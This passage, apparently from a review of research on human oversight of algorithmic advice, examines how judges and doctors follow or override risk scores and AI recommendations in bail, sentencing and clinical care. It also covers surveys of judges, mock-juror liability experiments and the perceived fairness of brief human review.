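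The increase is also surprisingly large. If all the extra output came from the 20% of judges with early training, each of them must have resolved almost a third more cases. Yet judges with targeted training logged in only about 1.5 times a week over the first 40 weeks and sent about five prompts a week. A few good prompts might save hours of drafting, and trained judges might have helped their colleagues. Even so, records of individual judges are needed to confirm such a large result from such light use.

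In the comparison group, 55% of judges called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The trial therefore measures what a specialised tool and a course added to whatever judges were already using, rather than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

### Why more rulings and fewer appeals may not mean better ones

Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals, because a court can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly. Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases in a district where the share of trained judges was 20 percentage points higher. This is less than 1% of the average rate and was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes.

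Even a clear fall in appeals would be hard to interpret, because people appeal when they expect to win and can afford to try. A poor tenant may accept a wrong ruling for lack of money, and a rich landlord may appeal just to gain time. AI can also make wrong rulings more convincing, so that fewer of them are appealed. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong, and losing parties appeal 20% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones, for a total of 29 appeals. Now suppose an AI assistant leads judges to make 150 wrong rulings per 1,000, but writes such convincing reasons that losing parties appeal only 12% of them. If they still appeal 1% of the right ones, there would be about 27 appeals, even though 50% more rulings were wrong.

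Appeal outcomes would be better evidence, but appeals in Pakistan can take years. The researchers instead had a GPT model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. These results are some evidence that quality did not fall sharply. But a language model may rate prose higher when another language model helped to write it, and a well-argued ruling can still be wrong on the facts. A stronger test would have experienced judges decide a random sample of the cases from the complete files, without seeing the original rulings.

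## Records of deployed systems: who overrides and with what result

Court and hospital records cover years of ordinary use by many decision-makers, which few trials do. The Dane County trial compared bail decisions with and without a risk score, but it could not show whether some judges override a tool better than others, or whether judges lose interest in it after a few years. One study of New York City's records covers more than 130 times as many cases as the trial.

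Overrides in these records are hard to evaluate because nobody randomised the advice. The records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. The omitted payoff problem is that an apparent mistake may instead reflect the judge's preferences. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) faced this problem when it looked for prediction mistakes by New York judges without knowing their preferences. Records also seldom show whether the judge or doctor looked at the advice.

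### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most careful attempt to evaluate overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation was to detain if the new-arrest score was 6, as it was in about 16% of cases, and otherwise to release, usually with regular check-ins.

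Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Being stricter than the algorithm's designers therefore doesn't affect how a judge compares with the algorithm. A judge does better or worse only by ranking defendants differently, depending on whose ranking is more accurate.

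The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. To estimate what those people would have done if released, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

Take an invented judge who releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 128 (16%) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 800 with the lowest scores, but this judge jailed 100 of them. Other judges released more or fewer of their own low-scoring defendants:

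| Share of low-scoring defendants released | Share of those released who miss court or are arrested |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 13.5% |
| 100% (extending the line) | 14.0% |

If the line holds, 112 of the 800 people released by the algorithm would have missed court or been arrested, so this judge's overrides added 16 such cases.

In the real data, judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

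The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm (margin of error about 78% to 100%) is much firmer than the estimated share who did worse than chance (about 42% to 97%).

The comparison with chance depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the court had released everyone. Among the 83% whom the court did release, the rate was 15.9%. These figures imply a rate of about 9% for the jailed defendants, so the court was jailing people who were safer than those it released. But if the true figure for all defendants was 16.7%, near the top of the estimate's margin of error, the rate for the jailed defendants would be about 20%, and the judges would have been right to think them riskier.

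The main result barely changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, or when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group of defendants the researchers examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. This makes it unlikely that the judges were just pursuing a different legal goal. Ninety-five percent of judges did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm.

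The result depends heavily on the near-random assignment of cases. If the researchers did not use it and simply assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges used

Judges who did well probably differed from other judges in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, such as details in the report that did not enter the score. They did not override less often, and they used the facts that the algorithm also had, such as age and criminal record, in much the same way as other judges.

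Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the stronger group gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to demographics such as race. The stronger judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. The weaker judges relied more on cash bail and did especially badly when they used it.

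Weaker judges were less likely than stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or whose address was in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, even though that accusation did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also overreacted to news. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly moved. The judges could learn almost nothing about the next defendant from the arrest, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Across all judges, the release rate dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white ones. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar pattern in medicine, where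 a doctor whose patient has just had a complication with one method of delivering a baby is more likely to switch to the other for the next patient.

The evidence about the two groups is weaker than the evidence for the 90% figure. Results for individual judges were too imprecise to grade them reliably, so the researchers put a judge in the stronger group if the estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. That group could therefore include judges who were probably somewhat worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the stronger judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half.

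### Should the city remove discretion?

If 90% of judges make things worse by overriding, the obvious conclusion is that they should not be allowed to. On average, the city would gain more from avoiding the bad overrides than it would lose by giving up the good ones.

This conclusion is risky to apply elsewhere, because these judges had unusually little to add to the algorithm's advice. They generally decided from the report, before hearing from the defendant or either lawyer. Hearings took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The judges therefore had little chance to learn, for example, that a defendant had missed court because he was in hospital. The study is good evidence against overrides based on the report alone, but weaker evidence against overrides made after a proper hearing.

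Cash bail also complicates the results. The researchers count a defendant as jailed if the judge set bail and the defendant could not pay it. Some safe defendants may have stayed in jail because they were poor, while risky defendants with money may have gone free. A judge who misjudged what defendants could afford would then seem bad at predicting their behaviour. Ending cash bail might therefore achieve part of what ending judges' discretion would.

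Some of the stronger judges' success may also have come from the drug treatment or supervision they ordered after deciding on release, rather than from better prediction, if those measures helped people stay out of trouble. An algorithm that only chose whom to release would not reproduce that part of their advantage.

The city also could not easily reserve discretion for the best judges. The top ten per cent are about six of the 62, and the data do not reliably identify them. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but that is a poor basis for deciding which judges may override a tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the facts that good judges use to the algorithm, and giving judges regular feedback about the people they release. Both seem more promising than changing nothing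 or taking the decision away from judges everywhere.

### Leniency for the young in Virginia

Bail law in that city allowed judges only one aim, but sentencing has several, so an override that looks like a mistake about risk may have another purpose. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It recommended the lowest-risk quarter for diversion, meaning probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence.

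Judges followed 44% of these recommendations. The tool still affected sentencing. Defendants who scored just too high for a recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But the overall rate of incarceration did not change, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset more lenient ones for people with low scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

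Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while having been in prison or jail five or more times added only 9. But judges tend to see youth as a reason for leniency. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and sentencing guideline. Women and unemployed people also received more leniency. Black defendants with high scores received slightly less leniency than white defendants with similar scores, a difference that is much harder to defend as serving a legitimate aim.

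If judges had fully complied with the risk tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. Judges were free to depart from the tool, and the actual increase was 4 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges were right to depart from the tool depends on whether a 20-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, which a risk score does not measure.

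Stevenson and Doleac also looked for signs that judges were correcting the tool's predictions. They built a second risk score and found no connection between it and the departures. That score used only recorded facts, so judges could still have been acting on information that wasn't recorded. Many sentences also came from plea agreements, so prosecutors probably proposed some of the departures.

The tool's influence appeared to fade over the years, which the researchers take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the decline should reassure people who worry that judges will rely too heavily on machines. It offers some reassurance about a simple checklist that conflicted with judges' views on youth, but a tool that agreed with those views, or that also wrote the reasons for the sentence, might not lose influence.

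A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. It could only recommend raising the upper limit of the guideline sentence, yet after its introduction sentences for rape fell by about 24% on average. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them some protection if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime.

### The same predictions with new recommendations

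Kentucky's records offer a better test of this idea, because the state changed its recommendations without changing its predictions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. A checklist sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk in the same way throughout. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges set no cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up 90% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

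With the new recommendation, decisions without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. This suggests that judges respond to the recommendation itself, not only to what the tool predicts.

Part of the rise occurred because some judges were considering the prediction for the first time. Before the law, they could hear the risk level but did not have to. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself increased decisions without cash bail by 30% to 40% among people just below the high-risk cutoff. This is roughly 5 or 6 percentage points, since only about 16% of people just above the cutoff avoided cash bail. In another check, the rate of release without cash bail also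 rose by about 15 points among people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could see without a checklist that they were low-risk.

Albright's explanation for the change is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature that made it if a released defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* offers a related theory that a recommendation acts as a default, which judges and doctors are reluctant to depart from.

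The Kentucky data fit this explanation but also fit others. The recommendation was part of a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for overriding it. The study does show that the override rate depends on the risk level at which officials set the cutoff, as well as on how far judges believe the prediction. Before the law, judges set cash bail for most of the people it would have recommended releasing without cash bail, so even a judge who believed every prediction could have overridden recommendations from the day the law took effect by continuing to set bail as before.

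### New York's release recommendations

New York City set an even more lenient threshold for recommending release. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 first court appearances from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which predicts whether people will attend all their court dates, recommended release on recognizance (without bail or supervision) in 88% of these appearances.

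| | Violent felony | Nonviolent felony | Misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release on recognizance | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judge followed that recommendation | 30% | 51% | 83% |

The high figure for misdemeanours is not good evidence that judges rely on the tool. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), which runs the tool, points out that the state abolished bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies in 2020. Judges could still order supervision, but in many cases they could not have set bail, whatever they thought of the tool. Violent felonies are more informative because almost all remained eligible for bail. In those cases, judges set bail or ordered detention for 41% of the people the tool recommended for release.

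When the tool recommended release for defendants charged with a violent felony, judges granted release to 43% of those who were white, 32% of those who were Hispanic and 26% of those who were Black. The tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for each group. After the researchers adjusted for differences in charges, criminal history, housing and other recorded facts, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9.

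The part of the gap that disappears may still be unfair. Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation when the defendant had a criminal record or unstable housing, even though the tool had already counted both. This double counting, known as correlation neglect, most harms groups with longer records. The remaining 9 points could reflect discrimination or facts missing from the data. In a separate study of New York City, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same risk of misconduct.

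The argument that New York judges' overrides were mistakes depends on state law, which allows bail only to secure a person's return to court. Of the people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. The rate might have been lower among the people judges did not release, though the researchers cite other work showing that a violent charge does not predict missing court. The law is also not entirely clear, because it requires judges to consider facts that may have nothing to do with whether someone returns, such as whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Judges who set bail because they fear a violent crime are pursuing an aim the law does not allow, but they may still be estimating court attendance correctly.

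Goh, Rempel and Weill could not tell whether judges had looked at the tool, so some may not have been responding to it at all. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations, compared with about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice, so they were probably just more lenient.

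### What happens when judges comply more often

In the RAND Corporation study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who usually follow release recommendations with judges who usually do not. They found that 15% of judges followed the recommendations less than 40% of the time and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed them often released more than three times as many defendants. Yet reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges complied more.

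The researchers conclude that the less compliant judges could release more people without harming public safety. This argument is stronger than one based only on released defendants because it compares everyone assigned to each group of judges. But it assumes that the less compliant judges would get the same results as their colleagues if they followed recommendations more often. Judges who follow recommendations may also differ in other ways, such as the conditions they set. The researchers could not explain about half of the variation in compliance from what they knew about the judges.

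These results and the finding that stronger and weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode equally often can both be true, because a court could jail far too many people and also choose badly whom to jail. Anwar and colleagues examine what happens when judges release more people, while Angelova and colleagues hold the number released constant and examine whether judges choose the right people to release.

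### Overrides in clinics

Doctors' overrides are easier to review because other doctors can read the notes and judge the treatment. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (Zeltzer and colleagues, 2025) reports such a review of 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Patients answered a chatbot's questions about problems such as coughs and urinary symptoms. The AI then suggested a diagnosis and treatment, which the doctor could see before making the final decision.

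The AI and the doctor agreed in 57% of visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' in 67%. They judged the AI's better in 21% of visits, the doctors' better in 11%, and the two equal in the rest. Using the AI's recommendation every time would have improved care in about 96 visits and worsened it in about 52. The AI was better at following guidelines and spotting warning signs, while doctors were better at adapting when a patient mentioned something new during the visit.

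K Health, which makes the software, funded the study and employed some of the researchers. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI. The study included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation, which probably improved the AI's results. As in New York, nobody knows whether the doctors had looked at the advice, so their disagreements with it may not be overrides.

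Hospitals have much longer experience with drug alerts, which warn doctors when a prescription may be unsafe. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. A high override rate is expected when most alerts are wrong, so it does not by itself show that doctors ignore computers, although it is often cited as evidence that they do. In the earlier example of a ward where sepsis is rare, 196 of 208 alerts were false. A perfect clinician there would override 94% of the alerts, but one who overrode the same share at random would dismiss about 11 of the 12 real cases.

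Override rates don't show whether doctors were right to override. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014), doctors overrode 77% of alerts about patients' allergies and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two alerts alike, when it should cut back the allergy alerts and find out why doctors dismiss the kidney alerts.

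People who depart from medical guidelines also vary in whether they have good reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in which most departures had no measurable justification and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, possibly because they knew more.

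### Is this algorithm aversion?

These records contain little evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city changed their decisions when the recommendation changed, and judges in Kentucky changed theirs with the recommendation even though the prediction stayed the same. Judges were most likely to depart from the advice for young defendants in Virginia and for people charged with violent felonies in New York. Differing aims, fear of blame and double counting explain these patterns better than the fact that the advice came from an algorithm.

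But the patterns do not rule out aversion to algorithms. A judge who ignored a risk score because it came from a computer would decide as before, and the overrides would then reflect that judge's own views about youth or violence. Aversion and differing aims can therefore produce the same pattern of overrides. Telling them apart requires knowing how the judge would have treated the same advice from a person.

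The mid-Atlantic city's records come close to allowing this comparison. In about 8% of cases, a pretrial officer recommended departing from the algorithm, so the judge had conflicting recommendations from a person and a computer. But a judge who sided with the officer might have been persuaded by the facts behind the recommendation, such as a threat to a witness, rather than because it came from a person.

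## Surveys, interviews and mock juries

Records of past decisions show how often judges and doctors override advice, but seldom why. Researchers can ask them, as well as the jurors, colleagues and members of the public who may judge the decision afterwards. The answers are evidence about reasons and expectations, not accuracy. A judge who calls a tool useless may be wrong, and a mock jury's verdict does not show whether a radiologist was careless. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, as the judges in the 1975 bail study were. Still, a doctor who expects a lawsuit may act on that expectation even if it is mistaken.

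### Federal judges and language models

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. About 62% of those had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, and judges preferred AI built into legal research services to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The survey covered language models and legal research tools but not risk scores. It asked how often judges used the tools but not whether they accepted the answers, so it does not measure reliance.

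The response rate was 22.3%, and only six appeals judges replied. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. Judges who use AI may have been more willing to answer, or more reluctant to admit using it. In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna calls the random sample a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. That is too generous, because the judges who were sampled chose whether to reply. If none of the 390 who did not reply had used AI, the share of all sampled judges who had used it would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but if they used AI at half the rate of those who replied, the share would be 38%, and the claim that most judges use AI would be wrong.

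The judges were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI in the courts. In written comments, many mentioned invented cases, and some had seen news reports of judges whose opinions contained AI errors. One had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Another said they would seriously consider resigning if they ever published an opinion with made-up citations. Others feared that clerks and lawyers would lose the ability to research and reason for themselves.

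Most of these complaints are about particular errors and their consequences, so they are weak evidence of a dislike of AI as such. A judge who has to check every citation may save little time by using AI, and can reasonably decide not to use it. One judge worried about missing a nuance when delegating work to either human staff or AI, but thought the risk was greater with AI.

Judges who avoid AI may still depend on it through their staff. About 40% said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, and the real share could be higher because judges do not see everything their clerks do. Only 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy.

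Doctors appear to be using AI more. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that 81% of physicians in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, used AI in their professional work, roughly double the 2023 level. The two surveys are not directly comparable. Professional work also includes tasks such as writing up notes, so the 81% may include doctors who never ask AI for a diagnosis.

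### Why Pennsylvania judges ignored a risk tool

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's Sentencing Commission, about a tool meant to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. The state introduced the tool in July 2020, but the judges overwhelmingly ignored it.

The tool gives each person awaiting sentence a score from 0 to 18 for the risk of a new conviction within three years of release, but the judge never sees the score. A small text box shows "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. When the box shows "Additional Information", the judge is supposed to order a presentence report, which might suggest an alternative sentence. An earlier version showed the score and how it compared with other people's. The Commission removed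 both after more than 100 people and organisations testified, mostly against the tool.

The judges had little use for what remained. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the state's most populous counties, presentence reports contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. In some other counties, the reports already included a different risk assessment. Some judges did not know where to find the recommendation, partly because the pandemic had disrupted the Commission's efforts to publicise the tool. Following the recommendation could also hurt the defendant. Pruss notes that a report can take 60 days, and a low-risk person facing a minor sentence might have to spend that time in jail.

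Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain the judges' behaviour. Even judges who called themselves "cheerleaders" for risk tools dismissed this one, and most of those interviewed wanted more data at sentencing. The argument is persuasive for the Pennsylvania tool, because a text box with the words "Additional Information" gives judges almost nothing to trust or distrust. But it is weak evidence of how the same judges would respond to a tool such as the PSA, which gives them actual scores.

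Distrust may also have mattered more than the judges' main reasons suggest. Most of them worried about racial bias or dehumanisation, and one said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." Pruss treats these worries as secondary. But a judge who dislikes risk tools has little reason to find out where the recommendation appears, so some of the unfamiliarity could result from distrust.

Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% agreed to an interview. Pruss thinks the judges who agreed probably knew more than average about risk tools, so other judges may have known even less about this one. The Commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing, so the judges probably did ignore it, as they said.

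### How jurors respond to an AI's warning

Doctors have to consider how their response to advice will look if a patient sues. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, they then answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. Some versions of each case included an AI, and some also gave its error rate. These are results for the brain bleed:

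| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, the doctor had missed a lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when it had not. Fewer jurors found against the doctor when given information about the AI's error rate.

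The radiologist may not have benefited when the AI also missed the bleed. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the two cases and five versions, about 133 people judged each version, and a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 17-point increase when the AI found the bleed is less likely to be due to chance.

Part of that increase is reasonable, since a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again. But the jurors considered one warning that they knew was right, while a radiologist sees many that are wrong. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans on which the radiologist sees nothing, and 50 of them do show a bleed. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 950 times. Only the 50 mistakes could lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed, and the jury in any such lawsuit would hear that the AI was right.

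Bernstein suspects that many people think AI is always right, and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it. This may be true of jurors who read that the AI had found the bleed. It is a weaker explanation for the drop from 50% to about 33% when the AI missed the bleed too, because agreeing with an AI that makes mistakes does little to excuse a doctor. If the error rate was low, those jurors may have concluded that a bleed missed by such an accurate AI must have been hard to see.

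The experiment also had no version in which a human colleague spotted the bleed. Jurors might judge a radiologist just as harshly for dismissing a colleague's warning, so the result does not show that they give more weight to a warning from AI.

### Defensive medicine

A doctor who fears such a jury may practise defensive medicine, ordering tests mainly for legal protection. Suppose a missed bleed is nine times as bad for patients as a needless follow-up test. By the rule for weighing errors, a radiologist should order the test when the chance of a bleed is above 10%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem 49 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2%.

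Each of the 1,000 flagged scans has a 5% chance of showing a bleed, so the fearful radiologist orders a test for all of them. The tests find 50 bleeds, which justifies 450 needless tests, but 950 of the tests are needless. In a hospital's records, this radiologist would appear to rely heavily on AI, despite thinking that nearly all the flags are wrong.

Radiologists might reduce their legal risk by reading a scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care. With two readings, the figure was 53%.

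The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading did not help the patient. The experiment also can't show how much jurors valued the second look itself and how much they valued an opinion formed without the AI. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer and each practice has to weigh the extra time against the legal risk.

Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports on an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, in which a physician accepted or rejected AI advice to give standard or nonstandard care. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. Together with Bernstein's results, this suggests that agreeing with the AI is often legally safer.

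In real trials, unlike in these experiments, jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and a good defence lawyer would explain how often the AI raises false alarms. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). But lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can matter even in cases that never go to trial.

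### The doctors' demand for protection

In November 2026, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under the AMA's proposal, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an earlier AMA framework, from October, that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who pays when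 someone makes a claim.

The AMA's argument is strong when doctors cannot check the advice. For example, an AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to verify what data it used. Suing the doctor would do little to prevent such errors, but a vendor that had to pay damages for them would have a reason to fix the product.

At present, a doctor's freedom to override a tool can protect its vendor from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim also quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

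Protecting doctors from liability for accepting wrong advice would give them less reason to check it. The protection also might not help the radiologist in the mock trials, because that patient's injury came from a bleed that the AI had found and the doctor had missed. A law that protected doctors who accept bad advice, but not those who reject good advice, would make it even safer to agree with the AI.

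The AMA's demand for performance data could help these doctors more, since information about error rates made mock jurors more lenient. Someone would have to collect that data, and hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their own systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### What colleagues think

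Lawsuits may push doctors towards the AI's answer, but concern for their reputation may push them away from using it at all. The 276 clinicians who gave physicians lower ratings for using generative AI worked in the Johns Hopkins health system, according to Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. They read about a physician who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in every version of the story:

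| How the physician used AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Overall healthcare experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Using AI only to verify the decision removed a little over half of the penalty in ratings of clinical skill. The clinicians still rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, giving it an average of 4.30 out of 7, and 4.96 for a version customised for their institution. A doctor in that health system could therefore believe that AI gives good advice, know that colleagues agree, and still prefer not to be seen using it.

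The low ratings may be fair, since a physician who lets AI take the lead in choosing a diabetes drug may really be less skilled than one who needs no help. The experiment also had no version in which the physician asked a specialist or consulted a textbook, so the ratings may reflect a penalty for needing help rather than for getting it from a machine. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people who seek advice can seem less competent even when the advice improves their decision.

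The effect may also be smaller now, because the clinicians answered in August and September 2024 and using AI has since become ordinary for physicians. They were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 people, so those with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. But reputation has practical consequences for doctors, because patients often find specialists through referrals from other clinicians.

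### Does a brief human check look fair?

Judges depend more than doctors do on public acceptance. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair. If people think a machine's judgment is less fair than a person's, courts that use AI could lose some public acceptance.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether keeping a human in charge solves this problem. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who made the final decision after reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

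Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone. On average, adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer barely examined the case. It closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. A court that looked only at the average would overlook people who still had doubts about AI-assisted decisions.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. A judge who approves every recommendation after a glance doesn't make the decisions more accurate, but many people would consider them as fair as ordinary judgments. A busy court could therefore win public acceptance without giving judges enough time to find errors. This worry is realistic, since bail hearings in one large US city usually lasted less than five minutes.

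The mock jurors, by contrast, were much more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice, possibly because they knew about a mistake and had to decide who was at fault, whereas Chen and colleagues asked participants how fair a procedure was. If so, the public may be content with brief reviews until one goes badly wrong, and then blame the judge for not looking more carefully.

### Blame or bias?

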